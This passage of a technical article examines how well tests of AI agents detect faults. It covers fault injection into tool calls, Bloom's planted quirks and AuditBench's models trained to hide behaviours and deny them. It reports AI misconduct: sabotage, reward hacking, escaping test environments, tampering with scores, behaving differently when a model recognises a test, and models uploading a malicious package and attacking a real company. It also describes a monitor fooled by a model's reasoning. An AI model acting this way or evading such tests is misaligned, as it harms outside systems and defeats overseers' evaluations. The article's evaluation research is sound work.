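A majority of three is weak protection against chance. If a single run differs from the original's usual behaviour with probability q, the probability that at least two of three runs differ is:

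3q²(1 − q) + q³

If the unaltered workflow departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, a mutant with no effect would have about a 10% chance of being killed by any one test and a 48% chance of being killed by at least one of six independent tests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that they report the remaining rate of false kills, but they give no figure. In a smaller trial, the reference suite ranked first and the random suite last, as in the main study, so chance probably does not explain the ranking, though it could still inflate every score.

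Requiring a majority of three runs to fail also hides real faults that show up only occasionally. If a mutant makes a forbidden call in 30% of runs, one test has a 22% chance of killing it. For the safety criterion, a single forbidden call could count as a kill, because the original workflow blocks such calls and random variation cannot make one succeed. This would raise the chance to 66%.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces the vote with statistical tests and allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 100 runs, the interval is 83% to 94%, and the verdict is still inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

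In this framework, a test suite kills a mutant if the verdict changes, if the success rate differs significantly and by more than a chosen minimum, or if the pattern of behaviour differs significantly. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. The paper's formula for comparing two versions gives 215 runs of each version if the success rate falls from 90% to 80%. With 100 runs per scenario instead of three, the mutation study would have needed almost a million runs.

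Testers can use fewer runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, which cut the average in Bhardwaj's experiments from 100 runs to 22. But Bhardwaj planted no regressions in those experiments and reports no mutation scores. The agents' success rate stayed at 100% throughout. Bhardwaj reports that comparing behaviour patterns detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail tests detected none. Without a known change to check against, we can't tell how many of those detections were false alarms.

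### How tools fail in practice

Kahani and Bagherzadeh based their operators on faults seen in agent code and issue reports, but the number of mutants of each type depends on the structure of the workflows and on a cap. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, come closer to representativeness. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects, and they injected each type of fault in proportion to its share of 13,824 reported failures:

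- In 71% of the reports, the tool returned an error message.
- In 19%, it returned a wrong or malformed result without an error message.
- In 10%, the result came late or never came.

These shares describe reports rather than failures in operation. Iannillo and colleagues note that people are more likely to report persistent faults that they can reproduce, and 91% of the faults in the injected mixture are permanent. They therefore call the mixture a stress profile.

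One study tested two open models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. An AI judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were injected, a drop of 60%. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model.

In 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain faults, no fault took effect. In 17 of these, the agent answered without calling any tool, and the judge still found the answer plausible. Tool faults cannot affect an agent that calls no tools, so these runs made the agents look more robust than they were. Without the 55 runs, the score dropped by 67%.

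### When contrary evidence arrives

Even when a fault reaches the agent, testers may misread the result. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to change a flight, and the tool reports success although the reservation has not changed. The agent then tells the passenger that the flight has been changed. If the agent had already seen that the reservation was unchanged, it ignored contrary evidence. Otherwise, its mistake was failing to check a confirmation that it had no specific reason to doubt.

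He and colleagues separate these cases by comparing when counterevidence arrives in each run with when the agent first uses the affected fact. Counterevidence arrives when the agent has seen everything it needs to recognise the false information. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result and concern the same reservation or item. First use is the first message or action that depends on the affected fact. Counterevidence can arrive before first use, after it or never. A run counts as adoption if the agent relies on the false information at any point.

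The researchers injected faults into simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. The faults moved a return date earlier, changed a payment type, substituted the wrong option for an ordered item, or suppressed an update while reporting success. For each fault, the researchers prepared 30 cases and confirmed that an agent could obtain evidence of the fault before first using the faulty result. They tested a model only on cases it had solved without the fault. This produced 1,191 runs, including repeats, and the fault reached the agent in all but two.

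The main analysis uses the first run of each case. For suppressed updates, the results were:

| | Evidence before first use | After | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the false fact | 17 | 27 | 57 |

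Agents adopted the false fact in 101 of 141 runs (72%). This is not the rate at which they ignored contrary evidence, because in 84 of those 101 runs they had seen none before they used the fact. In the 57 runs where agents saw contrary evidence early, they adopted the false fact in 17 (30%). They adopted it in all 84 of the other runs.

The models' overall scores mainly reflect whether they checked the reservation. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false fact in all 30 runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in one of 29. But DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread the reservation in time, so these runs cannot show how it would have responded to the evidence.

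A model that checks may also be more careful in other ways, so the difference between 30% and 100% does not by itself prove that early evidence prevents mistakes. He and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. When they removed a cue to reread the reservation in a paired experiment on 115 cases, runs with early evidence fell from 54 to zero and adoption rose from 76 to 115. The cue affected the agents' behaviour, but it may have done so in ways other than changing when they saw the evidence.

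Early evidence did not always stop agents from adopting a false value. When the researchers moved a return date to before the outbound flight, the tool result with the false date also contained the outbound date, yet agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. The evidence against a wrong payment type also came with the fault, and agents adopted the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

An agent's final position did not reliably show whether it had made a mistake earlier. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence of a suppressed update came too late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. When the agent had early evidence but adopted the claim, it still endorsed it at the end in 14 of 17 runs. A test that checked only the end of the conversation would therefore miss most of the runs with late evidence, even though the agent had already misinformed the customer.

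### Whether automated judges can recover the events

Reading every transcript by hand is slow, so He and colleagues checked whether software could do it. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled disagreements. Agents had adopted the false fact in 88 of these runs.

A language model that read the transcript, the tool descriptions and the company's policy identified adoption with an F1 score of 0.64. When the researchers also told it what was false and what would refute it, the score rose to 0.82. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, also reached 0.82 after the researchers adapted it.

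These scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent adopted the false fact in most of the runs, and a program that always answered "adopted" would score 0.85. The informed language model wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 non-adopting runs on which it gave a verdict. It seems to have detected that something was wrong with the run, rather than that the agent had relied on the false fact.

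The judges were worse at locating the first mistake. Among the 88 adopting runs, the informed language model identified its exact step in 49% and AgentRx in 51%. AgentRx recognised adoption in 93% of the adopting runs with early evidence but only 9% of those in which evidence never appeared. It could therefore score an agent like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which never checked its updates, much too highly.

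### Counting the conditions an agent meets

Natella's formula for coverage sums over combinations of a fault f and a sequence of inputs a. In ordinary software tests, engineers usually fix the sequence a in advance. De Rosa and colleagues ran the same fixed script, which included steps that used a storage volume, against every altered function in OpenStack, and the altered code ran in nearly every case.

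An agent's choices determine much of what it sees next, so testers control f but only part of a. In *SSCBench*, 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs with the same case and model varied between early, late and absent evidence. Differences between models were much larger. Two agents given the same list of faults may therefore undergo quite different tests.

A count of injected faults does not show whether the agent had a chance to discover them. DeepSeek V4 Pro went through all 30 suppressed updates, which gives 100% coverage of the cases. But the claim about ignored evidence depends on runs in which the agent had already had a chance to discover the suppressed update, and there were none. He and colleagues recommend reporting each adoption rate with the number of runs that met the condition it refers to.

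This condition also means that a strong claim takes more runs to support. A claim of 99% coverage needs 299 clean runs, and if it concerns agents that have seen contrary evidence, only runs with early evidence count. Across the five models, 57 of 141 runs qualified, so collecting 299 would take about 740. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, testers might never collect that many. They could put the evidence in the same tool result as the fault, as in the return-date cases, but then they wouldn't learn whether the agent checks.

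## Bloom: generated evaluations checked on models with planted behaviours

The airline and customer-service studies planted faults around a language model but did not change the model itself. To grade tests of the model itself, researchers need a model organism, a model they have deliberately given an unwanted behaviour. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Bloom, a program that writes and runs tests for any behaviour a researcher can describe. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tried the program on ten model organisms to see whether its tests would detect the planted behaviours.

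### From a description to a score

A researcher begins with a configuration file, called a seed, that describes the behaviour and sets details such as the number of scenarios and the length of each conversation. It may also include example conversations. Language models then carry out four stages:

1. **Understanding:** a model reads the description and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour might appear and why it matters.
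2. **Ideation:** a model invents scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, an imaginary user and instructions for the tested model.
3. **Rollout:** a model plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the tested model. It adapts to the replies, and stops when it thinks the behaviour has appeared or when it reaches the turn limit.
4. **Judgment:** a model reads each conversation and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. Another model then summarises the whole suite.

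The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. The test-running model tries to provoke the behaviour, so this rate does not measure how often the tested model would fail in service. Nobody knows how common these behaviours are, so Gupta and colleagues had no true rate to compare it with. They could only check whether Bloom's rates were higher for models with a planted behaviour than for the same models without it.

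### Ten planted quirks

The researchers planted each behaviour, or quirk, through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The quirks ranged from flattery to deliberately doing poor work on AI safety research. Each suite had 50 conversations, and the researchers generated three suites for each version of each model, both with and without example conversations in the seed, for a total of 6,000 conversations. The test-running model and the judge could not see the planted instruction.

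Anthropic's announcement of Bloom gives approximate elicitation rates for some of the quirks:

| Quirk | Ordinary model | Model with the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the dignity of objects | 0% | 68–72% |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 0% | 43–45% |
| Writes code that only passes the tests | 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (with example conversations) | 65% | 57% |

In fault-injection terms, the quirk is the fault and the suite is the detector. Bloom distinguished the model with the quirk from the ordinary model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the model with the quirk. This quirk resembles a mutant that behaves the same as the original program.

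### What nine out of ten supports

Nine detections in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 99.7%. Excluding self-promotion, as testers exclude equivalent mutants, leaves nine out of nine and an interval of 66% to 100%. Neither result is close to showing 99% coverage, the figure ISO 26262 lets chipmakers claim for an error-correcting code. Showing that would take 299 detections without a miss. The 6,000 conversations don't change this, because they make the result for each quirk more certain without adding quirks.

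Even these intervals are valid only if the ten quirks are a random sample of the behaviours that matter, but the researchers took them from an earlier Anthropic project. Diagnostic coverage also weights each fault by its failure rate, and nobody has such rates for quirks like defending the dignity of objects.

The experiment was also easier than most real uses of Bloom. Gupta and colleagues used exactly the same description to plant each quirk and to seed the suite meant to detect it, whereas a researcher who suspects a real model of some behaviour has to describe it without knowing precisely what form it takes. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 as the ordinary model unless they knew that it already showed the quirk, in which case they used Claude Sonnet 3.7. This is reasonable when checking a detector, but it makes the ordinary model easier to distinguish from the one with the quirk.

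A tester may have no ordinary version of the model for comparison, and cannot then tell from the elicitation rate alone whether a behaviour was planted. A rate of about 40% was normal for Claude on the coding quirk, but a similar rate on the deference suite resulted from a planted instruction.

### The judge and the test-runner

Bloom's oracle is the judge model. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two best judges, which probably explains part of those two judges' lead.

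A rank correlation measures only whether two judges put the transcripts in the same order. If a judge added two points to every score up to 8, the order would hardly change, but every transcript that people scored 5 or 6 would count as showing the behaviour. The researchers therefore also compared scores in three bands. Claude Opus 4.1 and people agreed most often in the lowest and highest bands, so the doubtful cases are mostly those near the threshold.

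The test-running model can matter as much as the judge. One quirk, called increasing pep, makes a model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Gupta and colleagues gave four test-running models the same scenarios and used the same judge for all of them. The average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by about six points with three of the test-running models, but by about one point with GPT-5.

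Any coverage figure based on the list of scenarios would be the same for all four test-runners. The planted instruction was also the same, so the low score probably means that GPT-5's side of the conversation seldom triggered the quirk, leaving the fault mostly dormant in fault-injection terms.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more stable than the rates. In a study of four Claude models' tendency to favour their own work, researchers measured how well the models' rankings agreed across different settings, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 for the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 for how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting. Anthropic's statement that the rankings stayed largely consistent is therefore better supported for first place than for the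 other three.

### Fifty conversations from ten scenarios

Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how many distinct scenarios a suite contains. At 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations has ten distinct scenarios, each in its original form and four variations. The model that summarises the suite also rates its diversity, and these ratings closely followed the setting.

Variations on one scenario carry less information than separate scenarios because their results tend to agree. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

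effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 50 runs, five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the suite gives about as much information as 17 independent runs. The correlation may well be high, since Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied little between versions of a scenario if it usually worked or usually failed.

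Raising the diversity to its maximum would remove this problem, but it would not guarantee coverage. Diversity measures how much the scenarios differ from one another, not how many of the possible situations they cover. One of the ten quirks, contextual optimism, makes a model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Fifty scenarios in which fifty different people ask for feedback would be very diverse, but they would not trigger the quirk if none of those people were Anthropic researchers, while ten versions of a single conversation with one such researcher could reveal it.

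Bloom's description of that quirk mentions the trigger, which prompts the ideation model to include it. Gaps are more likely where the description is general. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 questions to test political bias, the suites covered a fairly even range of topics whichever model wrote them. But GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, and Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models. No configuration produced many questions about culture, one of the three question types the researchers counted. They could see this gap only because their list of types came from outside Bloom.

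### Prompted and trained behaviours

A system prompt is an unusual place for a fault, because the unwanted behaviours that matter in deployed models are more likely to come from training, which spreads them across the model's weights. When the fault is in the prompt, the instruction is present in every conversation, and deleting one paragraph removes the behaviour.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model well behind today's best. Nine of the behaviours are also Bloom quirks. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which gave 56 models. The stronger method, KTO, penalises confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it reduced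 the share of test prompts on which the document-trained models confessed from about 51% to about 2%.

When the researchers named the behaviour and generated 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, all 56 models showed it more strongly than the original Llama. This test closely resembles Bloom's, so tests of this kind seem able to bring out trained behaviours. But the evidence is weaker because the scenarios came from the same program that had produced training conversations for all 56 models, including those that learned mainly from documents.

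Results were much worse when nobody named the behaviour. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% |
| Best additional tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest type of training | 51.3% |
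| Average over all tools, hardest type of training | 22.2% |

Bloom can test only for behaviours that someone has named, so these results are relevant to how much it could find in practice. If an investigator named 35.5% of a model's hidden behaviours and Bloom confirmed nine in ten of those, the overall detection rate would be 32%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different experiments. At that naming rate, a better suite for named behaviours could raise the total to 35.5% at most. Assumption coverage limits a fault-injection campaign in the same way.

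Averages can also hide a behaviour that a test has already found. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour and another tries to identify it. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and included two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher working with its results correctly identified all five models within two hours.

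The automated auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of results. For example, if ten of 2,100 conversations scored 10 and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would be 2.04. Bloom's elicitation rate would be only about half a percent, so testers looking for rare but serious behaviour need to read the highest-scoring transcripts.

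### How realistic a model organism is

Training a behaviour into a model does not make it representative either. Some of the tools in *AuditBench* seem to work by exposing traces of how the researchers planted the behaviour. The most successful tool makes the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. It found 87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, but gave only modest gains on models trained on conversations. A behaviour that arose by accident might leave no such traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely.

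Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking how often the planted behaviour appears, whether the model organism keeps the abilities of the model it came from, and whether its written reasoning and internal activity look natural. They examined 80 published organisms that follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms' reasoning scored 47% as high for naturalness as the original model's. They then planted the same rules with a different training method, which recovered much of the lost quality. Larger improvements in a model's general abilities tended to come with larger improvements in how well one tool for reading its internal activity revealed the rule.

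Both versions had the same kind of behaviour, but how it was planted changed how easy it was to find. Natella's realistic software faults in unrealistic places are a similar case. The proposed criteria are limited, though, because they measure how close a model organism stays to its original model, and a model that went wrong by accident in training might not stay close.

A more realistic approach is to plant the cause and let the behaviour follow, as DeepCrime does when it introduces a mistake before training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 real training tasks whose flaws let a model earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, although nobody had told it to attack anything. Anthropic's production models did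 not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

This model is better evidence of what flawed training can do than a model instructed to sabotage. It still does not show how often such behaviour arises, because the researchers deliberately collected the flawed tasks. Anthropic had flagged just over 10% of the tasks in the production mix for problems of any kind, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

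### When the model notices the test

A speed sensor fails in the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, so testing loses another assumption that holds for conventional hardware. If a model recognises a share w of the tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour is:

measured rate = w · s + (1 − w) · r

Here s is the rate when the model recognises the test and r is the rate when it does not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it recognises as tests and in 10% of those it does not. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate will be 4.6%. More tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no closer to 10%. If the model recognised every test, even 299 clean runs would give no evidence of how it behaves in use.

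In Bloom's published results for 16 models, only Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that they were in a test. The three Claude models also had elicitation rates at or near zero for two of the four behaviours, encouraging users' delusions and carrying out sabotage on instruction. Their low rates could reflect good behaviour, recognition of the test or both. However, Grok 4's rates were between 43% and 70% on all four behaviours, so recognition does not always go with a low rate.

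Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies developed for a companion tool that explores a model's behaviour more broadly than Bloom does. Some clues that a scenario is a test, such as unusual access to secret files, are part of the task and can't be removed without removing the test. Others come from unrealistic simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly. To reduce these, the developers rewrote the instructions for their scenarios and added a classifier that checks each message before the tested model sees it and triggers a rewrite if the message looks unrealistic.

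On Claude models, the rewritten instructions alone reduced recognition of the test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2% and the two together by 47.3%. In the invented example, a 47.3% reduction would lower the share of recognised tests from 60% to 32% and raise the measured rate from 4.6% to 7.2%, still below the true rate of 10%. The developers counted only cases where a model said it was in a test. They expect the changes to reduce unstated recognition too, but have no firm evidence of how much.

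To make the scenarios more natural, the developers placed opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation, among ordinary material. As a side effect, some models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, apparently because they missed the opportunity. Their scores improved even though the scenarios had not tested their behaviour in the intended situation. Most models misbehaved at about the same rate as before.

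Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic found this in September 2026, when it recreated a cybersecurity exercise in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those runs it had described at least part of the situation as fake. In such a case, s is higher than r, and the measured rate overstates the rate in conversations the model takes to be real. This is reassuring only if the model can tell real situations from simulated ones, and the original exercise had gone wrong because the model treated the real internet as a simulation.

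### Incidents as field data

The September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of secret text on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target.

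Records like these could be used for language models as bug reports were for software, where researchers counted real faults and then planted faults in the same proportions. Their advantage is that nobody designed the behaviour they record. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope, so this condition was missing from the list, as the slow clock was for the speed-sensor chip.

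Four incidents are too few to estimate proportions, and their overall rate is also uncertain. They include seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Anthropic found six of the seven runs in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 23,500. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of one in 69 million. The first rate is almost 3,000 times the second, and neither describes ordinary use. The seven runs are also not independent, because one outside partner built all the exercises.

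The record also includes only incidents that the search can recognise. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated, but flagged about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. A record compiled with such a monitor would underrepresent incidents in which a model explains its actions convincingly.

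Testers can still use an incident as a model for new tests. In the recreated exercise, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Mythos 5 in 82%. These figures estimate how often each model does harm once the conditions arise, although the automated auditor was also trying to provoke harm. To get a failure rate in service, testers would have to multiply the figures by how often the conditions arise, as with the lane follower in fog. Anthropic does not know that frequency, and says that building evaluations representative of behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

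Testers who replay the recorded transcripts don't have to invent a scenario, but the result depends heavily on which incident they replay. Claude Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay that began where Claude Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but it almost always continued when the replay began where an internal research model started to attack its target's neighbours. Both sets of replays began partway through another model's actions, so they may not show what Claude Opus 5 would have done from the start.

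Milder incidents are far more common, so their frequencies are easier to estimate, but a test suite that matched them could miss the kind of reasoning seen in the PyPI incident. Anthropic's classifiers flagged biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way around a rule it has recognised, in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for several recent models. For Claude Mythos 5, the most common form was the argument that the tests would not check something, which appeared in 42% of flagged episodes. The argument that a situation was not real, which resembles the model's reasoning in the PyPI incident, appeared in only 0.5%, so a suite of 150 tests in those proportions would probably contain one such test or none.
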